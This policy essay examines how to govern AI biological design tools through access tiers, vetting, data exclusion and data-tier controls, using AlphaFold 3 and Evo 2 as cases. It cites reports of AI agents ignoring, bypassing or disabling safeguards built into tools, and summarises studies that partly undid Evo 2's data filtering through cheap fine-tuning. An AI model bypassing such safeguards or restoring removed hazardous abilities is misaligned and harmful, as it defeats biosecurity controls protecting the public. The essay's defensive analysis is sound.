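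The computing threshold would probably catch very few models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The largest reported training run used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold, though Epoch AI had estimates for only a small subset of the models. It also thinks that a shortage of good data limits biological models more than a shortage of computing does. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, GovAI similarly doubts that computing thresholds would pick out the risky tools. The data criterion therefore looks like the more useful half of the 2024 proposal.

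### The Global Risk Index

A government, unlike a developer, needs to know which of the over a thousand existing biological tools to examine first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a policy research institute, published the Global Risk Index in September 2025 to help with this. Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the index.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identifies 1,131 tools in eight categories and assesses 57 of the most advanced. It rates each one on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combines the ratings into a composite score that places the tool in one of three bands: action recommended ("Red"), action to be considered ("Amber"), or no immediate action required. A Red rating therefore reflects how usable and obtainable a tool is as well as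 what it can do.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red and 15 as Amber, leaving 29 in the lowest band. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post about the *International AI Safety Report*, reports that 61.5% of Red tools are fully open, which is eight of the 13.

These figures describe the most advanced tools, not the whole field. The 13 Red tools are 23% of the 57 assessed but only about 1% of the 1,131, although some of the unassessed tools might also have been Red. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a student-style research project on national policies by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, notes that the index does not name the 57. Withholding the names avoids giving attackers a list of the most useful tools, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings or finding out whether a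 Red tool has close substitutes.

Availability counts differently in the index and in the uplift calculation. In the index, a tool that anyone can download presumably scores higher, because more people could misuse it. In the uplift calculation, that same availability suggests that withholding a similar tool would achieve little. A close copy of a fully open Red tool might also be rated Red, yet releasing it would add almost no uplift. A government can use the index to decide which tools to examine, but the rating is not enough for a developer to decide whether to release one.

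Developers can no longer restrict access to the eight fully open tools, and at most five Red tools still have anything left to withhold. Governments have to deal with the rest by other means. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. These measures include protecting biological tools and datasets, but also making it harder to get the materials for a weapon and preparing public health services well enough to deter an attack.

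The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will search for new tools automatically, use a language model to help sort them, and pass the priority cases to experts. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that will let developers enter a model's characteristics and planned release, then estimate the risk and suggest safeguards.

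RAND's description of the calculator does not mention substitutes. The observatory could supply information about them, since an up-to-date catalogue of comparable tools is much of what a developer needs to estimate q. If only governments can see the useful details, developers would have to ask a government to make the comparison for them.

### Rating the skill an attacker needs

RAND has also developed a scoring tool with two scales, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool for artificial intelligence enabled biological design*, a summary of the RAND report. One scale rates how severe a biological modification would be, focusing on five functions of viruses. The other rates the technical capability an actor would need to carry it out, and RAND uses it to assess how much advancing AI helps people with less skill.

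This is closer to p − b than either NTI's levels or the index. If two tools can produce the same design, but one needs an expert to run it and the other needs only a graduate, the second opens the task to many more people. The severity scale also covers tools that "raise the ceiling".

The second scale, however, concerns the progress of AI in general. To judge a single release, an assessor would still have to compare the skill needed to use it with the skill needed to use tools that are already public.

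RAND proposes using the scores to set regulatory red lines and conditions on federal research funding. Funding conditions have an advantage because a funder can impose them before anyone has built the tool. There may be no public equivalent then, so a restriction has the best chance of denying the capability to determined actors.

### How NTI's framework weighs openness

Hosting a model restricts how people can use it, but Carter and Butchello note that it also reaches scientists who could not run the model themselves. They give Galaxy, a hub for biological data analysis, as an example. Some hosted interfaces also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights.

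Other scientists need the full model to review a paper, repeat its results or build on the work. Carter and Butchello say developers should accept these as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A journal's referee could then examine even a Level 4 model. People who pass the checks could still reproduce results, but a sceptical outsider without the right credentials could not test a published claim.

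Institutional email addresses, publications and conference appearances are easier to produce at an old and wealthy university than at a new institute, particularly in the Global South. Interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision. The framework therefore lets applicants offer a "reasonable explanation" when they lack other evidence, but an impostor can offer one too. An honest researcher at an unknown institute may look much the same on paper as an attacker with an invented one, so any rule that admits more of these researchers will probably admit some attackers.

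Vetting can also deter people who would pass. One interviewee said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought international users might be unable or reluctant to use a platform run by the US government.

Most scientific journals, and many funders, also make access harder to restrict by requiring authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. A US national laboratory that built a detailed epidemic model for government use found very few journals that would publish results from it without open access to the model.

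But exceptions are possible. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data and tools from a study in *Science* on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers wanted such a channel in 2012, but none existed.

### Who would pay for managed access

A Level 2 check can be a simple registration form, and many interviewees thought this would reduce risk without much burden on users. Someone still has to keep it running, which is hard for a laboratory whose students and staff leave every few years. Levels 3 and 4 require people to examine applications. Hosting adds computing bills and software maintenance. Smaller organisations in the case studies also mentioned legal fees for licences, while the national laboratories were confident they had enough staff and computers.

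*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees, suggests that academic incentives may discourage managed release, a problem that money alone would not solve. These committees reward publications, open code and open weights, and it took years to persuade them to value software at all. The writer expects that most would not recognise a managed release as a comparable achievement. A young researcher would therefore pay more to host a tool and get less credit for it. This is one person's experience, but it matters because universities produce most of the biological models that Epoch AI found.

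Carter and Butchello's proposals deal mainly with costs. They want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms, standard licences and better vetting methods. A shared platform could check users and maintain tools for many laboratories. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform with broad and equitable access for its own biological AI tools. One participant suggested that journals should create or support platforms for the tools they publish.

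A platform could also help developers' careers, though less directly. It could show how many people use a tool, which would give its developer some evidence of impact to show a committee. If journals accepted a managed release as sufficient for publication, the developer could still publish the paper. Carter and Butchello make a general call for funders and governments to create incentives, but they do not propose specific changes to how universities judge their staff. They also do not estimate what the platforms would cost, although interviewees expected them to be expensive.

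### Letting institutions vouch for users

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose moving much of the vetting from the developer to the researcher's employer. They base this on the rule that banks must identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that software cannot yet reliably judge whether a new biological sequence is dangerous, so a host should pay more attention to who is asking.

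The system has three tiers. First, a university, company or other research institution confirms the researcher's identity and purpose, and the host decides which institutions to trust. Second, the host screens the model's outputs for resemblance to known hazards. Third, the host looks for patterns over time that do not fit the stated research.

The second tier leads to human review rather than automatic refusal. If a researcher working on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can see that the sequences fit the project and let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who claims to study mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer investigation.

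Under NTI's framework, the developer or a platform checks each person, whereas Feldman and colleagues rely on institutions that already know their staff. Relying on institutions would cost hosts less and would give institutions a reason to be careful, because a host could cut off an institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people. It would be harder on independent researchers, though they could find an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people without an affiliation to use the most powerful tools on their own. Carter and Butchello's interviewees were more worried about excluding such people.

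Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts share a list of excluded users, so that someone expelled by one host cannot simply move to another. The list is meant to lower q in the calculation, but it works only while participating hosts run all the good substitutes. One open-weight equivalent would defeat it, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their system requires developers not to release such tools openly.

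They also acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and that a legitimate employee could misuse a tool slowly and carefully. They expect the system mainly to deter lone actors and make misuse easier to trace. They have not tested it, so their claim that it would cause researchers little inconvenience is a prediction.

### What developers do in practice

Few developers add safeguards or assess their models' risks. Epoch AI found safeguards in 3.2% of the models it surveyed, almost the same share as in a smaller survey of 375 tools that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5% of the models and tested 2.3% for dangerous capabilities.

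Even these low figures overstate how common safeguards are among biological tools, because the survey includes leading language models. Of those language models, 95% have safeguards, but only 1.4% of the other models do, or roughly 17. About two-thirds of these 17 had safeguards added after the main training, and about a third had hazardous data filtered out. Only 6%, apparently a single model, screened requests or outputs during use. Carter and Butchello see such screening as one of the main advantages of hosting.

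A language model extracted most of the survey's information from published papers, so the survey would omit any safeguard that a paper did not mention. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard that the language model reported, but this would not reveal the ones it missed. The survey also does not show whether the safeguards work.

A low rate is not necessarily a failure, because many biological models pose little risk and NTI's framework requires no restriction on Level 1 tools. The share of Level 3 and Level 4 tools with suitable access controls would be a more important figure, but neither survey includes it. The closest evidence is the Global Risk Index's finding that most Red tools are fully open, which suggests that developers are not limiting open release to harmless tools.

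Epoch AI's figures also show how easily others could replace many models. Developers shared the training data for 46% of the models and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% were available solely through a hosted interface. About one in five was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, most often one from ESM-2, a family of protein models. When the original model and the fine-tuning data are both public, a competent group can repeat the fine-tuning, so withholding the finished weights gains little time.

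Voluntary rules would have to reach many people to change this. The tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, and even the 57 finalists came from 24. GovAI argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed for biological tools than for leading language models, which only a handful of companies produce. A single laboratory that ignores the rules can supply a substitute that makes everyone else's restrictions pointless. But it would need the right data, and data for the most worrying capabilities are still scarce.

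## What restricting a biological tool has achieved

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is a useful test of how long a restriction on a biological tool lasts, because the release dates of AlphaFold 3 and the models that replaced it are public. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs form when they bind to each other. Researchers could download and modify its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind at first kept the new model on its own computers.

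### AlphaFold 3 and the models that matched it

DeepMind and its drug-design spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 and described it in *Nature*. They released neither the weights nor the code. Google instead offered scientists a free website for non-commercial research, according to *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. The website allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules, so outsiders could not try the model on a new drug candidate.

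Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody could properly check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims or use the model on a large scale. Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten who wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but the ten expected that turning this into a working program would take months. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months.

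Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but researchers had to apply for the model weights. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that approval took two or three days.

By then other developers had caught up. In August, the Chinese technology company Baidu described its replica in *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024). On 9 September, Chai Discovery offered a comparable model, described in *Introducing Chai-1* (2024), through a free website that drug companies could also use. On 20 November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted Boltz-1 with its weights, code and training data.

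| Date in 2024 | Days since the announcement | What outsiders could get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 0 | AlphaFold 3 through a website | Ten predictions a day, non-commercial use |
| 9 September | 124 | Chai-1's weights and the code to run them | Non-commercial use |
| 11 November | 187 | AlphaFold 3's weights | Approved applicants, non-commercial use |
| 20 November | 196 | Boltz-1's weights, code and training data | Permissive licence |

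The restriction therefore kept a downloadable equivalent from the public for about four months, or six and a half months if only equivalents without limits on use count. The four-month figure is the relevant one for misuse, because a licence that forbids commercial use would not deter someone planning an attack.

During those four months, DeepMind was withholding something valuable. In DeepMind's own comparison, reported by Quanta Magazine, AlphaFold 3 was about 76% accurate at predicting how proteins bind small molecules, compared with 52% for the best alternative tools and 42% for RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a rival from the University of Washington.

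The evidence that the new models closed this gap is good but indirect. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1*, compared their model with Chai-1 on 592 structures and found the two roughly equal. They had asked DeepMind for AlphaFold 3's weights but had not yet received them, and they relied on earlier results showing that Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks. Their first version also made some odd mistakes, such as placing one protein chain directly on top of another.

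### Who built Boltz-1

Boltz-1 was built in four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, although the preprint does not give a development time. Two of the three lead developers, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, were doctoral students, and the third, Saro Passaro, was a research affiliate. The preprint lists eight more authors, including two professors who advised the project, so it is not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that three MIT students built the model.

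The team also needed far more computing power than its laboratory had. Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* quotes Corso as saying that the biggest challenge was the scale. The US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics, supplied many of the processors. Even so, the main training run took only about a quarter of the computing time of AlphaFold 3's, which Wohlwend and colleagues attribute partly to their technical improvements.

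This was a small team of specialists with excellent connections. Its success is strong evidence that a state programme could have done the same, and reasonable evidence that an organised group with trained staff and money could have. It provides little evidence that a novice could have, or a trained individual who would have to find the computers without attracting attention.

### Why the restriction was so short

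DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights, but it described the model in enough detail that a competent group could produce both fairly easily. The MIT team worked from the *Nature* paper's supplement and trained on public data, mainly the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that biologists have determined over decades.

AlphaFold 3's limits also helped create demand for a substitute. Drug companies wanted a tool they could use commercially, and MIT News writes that the limits "kicked off a global race" to build one.

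DeepMind's motives were at least partly commercial. According to a *Nature* report reproduced in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company first defended the website as a balance between research access and "protecting commercial interests". Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry, but its announcement did not give biosecurity as the reason for withholding the weights. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal's general approach is to consider biosecurity among many factors when deciding whether code must be available.

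AlphaFold 3 is therefore a better test of how quickly others can replace a valuable tool than of how well a security restriction works. A developer worried about misuse could also withhold the pseudocode, or build the tool on private data. A narrow tool for studying dangerous pathogens would also attract fewer rivals than one that drug companies want. Both differences should make a security restriction last longer, though this one case can't show how much longer.

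For six months, reviewers and other scientists could not run AlphaFold 3 freely, and chemists could not test one of its main advertised uses. It is hard to identify a comparable loss for attackers. The model predicts structures and does not propose designs, so it seems closer to the harmless end of NTI's scale.

### The Microsoft and IBBIS scheme

In 2025, Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) set up tiered access to material from the DNA-screening study. According to Carter and Butchello, the study team had concluded that some of its data and tools could help people get around the screening.

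Here the partners imposed the restriction for security reasons from the start, and they restricted selected material from one project instead of a tool that thousands of biologists wanted to use. Few honest researchers lose anything by it. Companies also have less reason to spend months rebuilding the material, since it has no obvious market.

The scheme also gives the restricted material obvious legitimate users. People who improve screening software need to know its weaknesses, and a secure channel lets them learn about these without making them public. If they fix the weaknesses, the withheld material becomes less useful to an attacker, so even a temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit. A similar benefit was unlikely with AlphaFold 3, because its restriction did not involve a particular weakness that anyone could repair.

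The scheme depends on nobody publishing equivalent material elsewhere. A skilled group could also study the same question itself, but it would have to repeat the work and know which results mattered.

### Using another public tool

A person who is denied access to a restricted tool has three main options: using an equivalent public tool, rebuilding the restricted one, or stealing it. In the calculation, q is the chance that at least one of these works.

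A public tool is the easiest option and the only one a novice could plausibly use without much help. The user only has to run the software and interpret the results, and AI agents can increasingly assist with both.

The range of public tools is growing. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) introduced a protein design model that is ten times faster than the version released earlier the same year and combines abilities previously spread across several specialised models. This matters for access as well as performance, because users have fewer decisions to make when they don't have to choose and connect several programs.

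But a public tool can replace a restricted one only if it can do the same job. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that specialised biological models still beat large general ones at specific tasks. A restricted tool built for a narrow task may therefore have no good public equivalent, even as general models improve.

Outsiders may also be losing access to the best commercial tools. Teran describes a growing divide between open models and those trained on private data. Isomorphic Labs attributes large gains in its newer drug-design system to unpublished data and methods, and it gives outsiders no access to its latest models. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies are similarly training OpenFold3, an open model of the same kind as AlphaFold 3, on their own data to make a more powerful version.

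Finding out whether this route is widening or closing would require comparing the best public and private tools on the same tasks at regular intervals. A shrinking gap would mean q is rising. The tests would have to cover the tasks that matter for misuse, because a public model could catch up at predicting drug binding and remain poor at something more dangerous. Private developers would also have to let a trusted evaluator test their models. Teran warns that limited access makes it harder for outsiders to know what these models can do.

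### Rebuilding the restricted tool

Rebuilding takes more skill, as well as computers, data and time. A state programme has all of these, and a well-funded group might. Until recently, a small group without a machine-learning specialist could not have attempted it.

The Boltz-1 team's experience suggests that computing and data are the main obstacles once a method has been published. The team did not have to repeat DeepMind's discovery, but it still struggled with the amount of computing and with many irregularities in the data, which took expert knowledge to sort out. Wohlwend said there were "no shortcuts" to acquiring that knowledge.

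Rebuilding a restricted tool is getting easier if each new rebuild takes fewer people, less time or less computing. The baseline is Boltz-1, which took the MIT team four months and roughly a quarter of the original's main training time. Later teams will have an easier job than the MIT team did because they can start with its published code and cleaned data. An attacker can therefore use a single successful rebuild both as a finished substitute and as a base for building something else.

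Keeping the essential data private makes this route harder. Withholding code alone probably matters less each year, because language models have become good at writing it.

### Stealing the tool

A state intelligence service, a capable criminal group or an employee with access could steal the original tool and use it at full performance without needing to understand how the developer trained it.

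There is little evidence about how often people get around restrictions on biological tools. The closest case in Teran's review involves a language model, Claude Mythos. Reports of unauthorised access to it appeared within days of Anthropic announcing its limited release in April 2026. Unauthorised access to a hosted model is less serious than theft of its weights, but the reports suggest that a short list of approved users is not enough to keep everyone else out.

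DeepMind's November release put AlphaFold 3's weights on researchers' computers at many institutions, and poor security at any one of them could have let a thief copy the weights. The thief would have gained little, because Chai-1 was already available. Distributing a Level 4 tool with no public equivalent in the same way would be much riskier.

Confirmed leaks or copies on file-sharing sites would show that people can get a restricted model's weights without permission. A lack of known leaks would not show that the weights are secure, because a state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft. Security tests in which outside experts try to take the weights would provide better evidence. Keeping the weights inside a protected system and giving fewer people copies should make theft harder, although neither removes the risk from a dishonest employee.

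### Can an agent rebuild a tool from public papers?

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum raised the possibility that AI agents will weaken restrictions on biological tools by making the tools much easier to rebuild. Developers of restricted tools usually publish papers, instructions and test results, and other researchers publish related software. The Forum argues that agents "may increasingly be capable" of combining these materials to approximate part of what a restricted tool does. Agents may also find a different public tool or combination of tools that does the same job, or help someone restore abilities that a developer removed from a model.

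If this is right, agents would matter most to people who could not rebuild a tool themselves, because a state programme's chance of finding an equivalent, q, is already high. In the earlier example, the small group's q was 30%, and releasing the model added 0.21 percentage points to its chance of success. If agents raised q to 60%, releasing the model would add only 0.12 points, so withholding it would achieve little more than half as much as before.

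The Forum's evidence does not yet show that agents can recreate a withheld tool. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could perform initial tasks in choosing and operating biological tools, but using an existing tool is easier than recreating one that the agent cannot access. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. Those experiments concern tools that the agent already has.

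Teran's interviews bear more closely on whether people can rebuild a restricted tool. Experts told her that coding agents had made the code behind biological tools more accessible, and that people were also using agents to create new tools. These are informed opinions about ordinary research, and they don't include any measurement of how well an agent's version compares with a restricted original.

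The Forum says in its brief that developers should test for the ability to rebuild a restricted tool from public information. Its statement that agents "may be able" to coordinate several advanced tools across a whole project in the near future is also a forecast. The Forum's members build many of the leading agents, so they are well placed to run these tests, and the results would be more useful than another general warning.

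A convincing test would give an agent the public material about a harmless restricted tool and a fixed amount of computing to recreate it, then compare the result with the original. The size of any remaining gap would matter, because a version that works half as well might be enough for one task and useless for another.

A coding agent can save the months that Wankowicz and colleagues expected a programmer to spend on AlphaFold 3's pseudocode, but it cannot supply unpublished experimental results, and somebody still has to pay for the computers. I expect agents to weaken restrictions on tools trained with public data well before they weaken restrictions on tools that depend on private data.

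### What a delay is worth

Even a four-month delay can have some value. In the earlier example, withholding the model reduced the risk from the small group by 0.21 percentage points a year until a public replica appeared, or 0.07 points over four months. That figure covers only one imaginary group, and the total could be larger if there were many such groups.

Delaying a tool's release could give people time to improve lasting defences such as DNA synthesis screening. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, and companies that screen orders check the sequence and the customer before making anything. The Forum calls screening a chokepoint because a digital design has to become physical material before it can do harm. Screening applies whether the designer used a restricted tool, a public replica or a stolen copy.

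Suppose better screening reduced the small group's chance of success by a quarter. If the group had the model, its chance would fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Withholding the model reduces the chance by 0.21 points before a public replica exists, but by only 0.03 points afterwards. Screening would then be much more useful, although the assumed reduction of a quarter is invented and a state that makes its own DNA could avoid the check entirely.

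The law has moved much more slowly than the developers who replaced AlphaFold 3. In spring 2026, nearly two years after DeepMind's announcement, Teran still described the US screening framework as voluntary. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 4 February, which would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Teran thought it unclear whether the bill would advance in the following 6 to 18 months. Campaigners were still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping in a June 2026 open letter, which the Forum cited the next month.

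Even a mandatory rule would need regular updates. Teran reports criticism that the bill relies too heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, since AI tools may produce designs that don't resemble them. Some experts want screening to consider what a sequence would do. The Forum says that upgraded software detected some AI-altered sequences of concern in recent tests, which is encouraging but far from a guarantee.

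A delay of a few months could be enough to update software at companies that already screen, but passing a law, writing the regulations and bringing every other supplier into line takes longer. A developer that withholds a tool to give defenders time should therefore say which defence it expects to improve, who will do the work and how long it will take. If the work will take several years and a replica is likely in four months, the work has to start long before the tool is ready.

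## Controlling the data behind biological tools

Teams matched AlphaFold 3 within months, partly because its training data were public. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want governments to control certain data before any model is trained on them.

### Why data may be the scarce input

Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of structures it learned from, cost about $12 billion, or 12,000 times the 2021 training cost. The $1 million covers computing but not the salaries of the people who developed the method, though no plausible salary bill would make up the difference.

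Biological tools need so much data because biologists do not know most of the rules that the tools have to learn. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) contrasts these tools with programs that play chess or Go, which can improve without further data because programmers know the complete rules of those games. Nobody can write down the rules that connect a genome to an organism's behaviour, so a model has to infer them from examples. Well-curated datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on the National Academies' findings.

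The Protein Data Bank cost $12 billion to produce, but anyone can download it for free. A high production cost keeps data from an attacker only while the people who paid for the data keep them private. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but say there is real uncertainty, partly because a small dataset might be enough for some harmful tasks. They add that AI agents could help assemble new datasets from information scattered across published papers, and that drug companies and research funders are paying for a great deal of new data.

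### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Some developers have tried to control data themselves by leaving hazardous material out of training. The two best-known examples are Evo 2 and ESM3.

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a US research institute, and its partners. They trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from across the living world. They included the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they did not want an open model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that infect humans. They released the model in full, including the weights, the code and the training dataset. The version published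 in *Nature* about a year later, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), describes the same full release.

The exclusion worked, according to the measures Brixi and colleagues used. One was perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next item in a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly has a perplexity of 4. Righetti and colleagues later measured a median of 3.6 for the smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which is not much better than guessing. Brixi and colleagues also found no correlation between the model's scores for mutated viral proteins and laboratory measurements, although Evo 2 rivalled the best models on human and bacterial proteins. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were "effectively random".

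EvolutionaryScale also limited the data behind the version of ESM3 that researchers can download. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles protein function. Users have to log in and accept a non-commercial licence to get the weights.

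ESM3's developers used an existing performance benchmark as a safety test of the exclusion, with a low score on the excluded subject as the desired result. The Center for Health Security (2024) called this approach promising, in a field with very few public methods for assessing risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusion "noticeably reduced" ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks, but gives no figure.

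A model that scores low on these tests captures almost nothing about human viruses, so it is also a poor tool for medical research on them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus would evolve and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

### How long exclusion lasts

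Brixi and colleagues warned that later training might undo the exclusion, and it partly did. In the case study by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly restore the missing ability over a weekend for about $760. Black and colleagues had already reported a partial recovery in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe another that took less than an hour on a single processor.

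These researchers recovered only a weak ability. In the weekend experiment, the improvement was not statistically significant on sequences the model had not seen during the extra training. Wei and colleagues found that the model's predictions about mutations correlated with the real effects at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and judged this far too low for reliable misuse. Righetti and colleagues think the present risk from Evo 2 is most likely low even with the ability restored, because other public models already do better, and they chose the experiment for that reason.

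Wei and colleagues also found that the published model contained usable information about the excluded subject even without further training. This information did not appear in the model's ordinary output, but the researchers used it to make predictions about as good as those of a model trained on unfiltered data. Testing only the output had therefore made the exclusion look more thorough than it was. Chan and colleagues suggest that interpretability research, which examines models' internal workings, could help check whether an ability is really gone.

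Exclusion still limits people who use a model without modifying it. In the earlier example, a hypothetical small group has a 0.1% chance of success without the ability and a 0.4% chance with it. Assuming no other model offers the ability, exclusion would hold the average chance for such groups to 0.13% if one in ten could restore it in full. If eight in ten could, the average would be 0.34%, and exclusion would achieve very little. The second case becomes more likely as coding agents improve.

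Excluding data from a model's training will not do much to stop a determined actor if anyone can download the data for free, because restoring the lost ability then takes a few days of work and a few hundred dollars. The protection should last much longer when the data are not public.

Leaving out more data would not solve the problem and would do more damage to research. According to the National Academies, scientists can rarely tell which training data lead a model to a particular prediction. Scientists therefore cannot identify in advance the few data points that would let a model predict that a virus will become more harmful, and remove them while keeping those that let it confirm that a vaccine virus is harmless. The main option is to cut whole categories, as Evo 2's developers did. The National Academies consider this impractical on a large scale because the best models depend on using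 all available data. They recommend that US agencies treat biological databases as strategic assets and make more high-quality data public.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Developers who leave out viral data today make their best guess at what is dangerous, as Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. She and eight others proposed the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework, which would replace these guesses with common rules, applied before the data reach developers.

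The group knows the weaknesses of exclusion well. Pannu and another member, Tina Hernandez-Boussard, are among the many co-authors of the Evo 2 preprint, and six of the group's nine members worked on the study by Black and colleagues that partly undid Evo 2's data exclusion. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues published a shorter version of the proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in *Science* in February 2026. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

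The proposal sorts data into five tiers according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Tier | What a model could learn | Who may use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users admitted under managed access | Usage logs, alerts for odd behaviour, download limits |
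| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for outbreaks in animals, such as which species a virus infects | Users with an accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits that matter for human disease, such as how easily a virus spreads | Users with approval for a specific use | The same, plus a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than known strains | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and records of where data came from |

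Two datasets about the same virus can fall into different tiers. A plain genome sequence would normally be BDL-1, while measurements of how changes to that genome affect the virus's spread among people would be BDL-3 or BDL-4. The name deliberately recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories, but a dataset's tier does not depend on the level of the laboratory that produced it.

Many of the tools that Carter and Butchello would put at Level 4 would presumably have been trained on data in the top BDL tiers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the two proposals as complementary, with tiered access governing who can use the tools and BDLs governing what data the tools can be trained on.

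Several of the safeguards are not ready. Hidden marks in a dataset would help officials trace a leak, but making them survive editing is hard. A provider could plant fake records and treat any access to them as a sign of misuse, but only if it can keep honest researchers from using them by accident. Software that recognises people by how they type and move a cursor would need to observe each user for months. Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible. Simpler measures, such as logs, download limits and hardware keys, are already familiar in computer security and could start much sooner.

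### Working inside a secure environment

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, the main safeguard is what Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment. Users submit code, which runs on isolated computers where the data is kept, and only results that pass a check can leave. With an ordinary database, an approved user downloads a copy, and the provider has to trust that person from then on.

Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to train a model on BDL-3 data. She and her institution sign an agreement limiting her to a stated project. She logs in with more than one proof of identity and runs her training program on the environment's own computers. Before any results leave, a person checks them for private information, as some health research environments already require, and for dangerous sequences or instructions. She can take out summary statistics but not the weights of a model trained on highly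 hazardous data, because the weights could be hazardous too.

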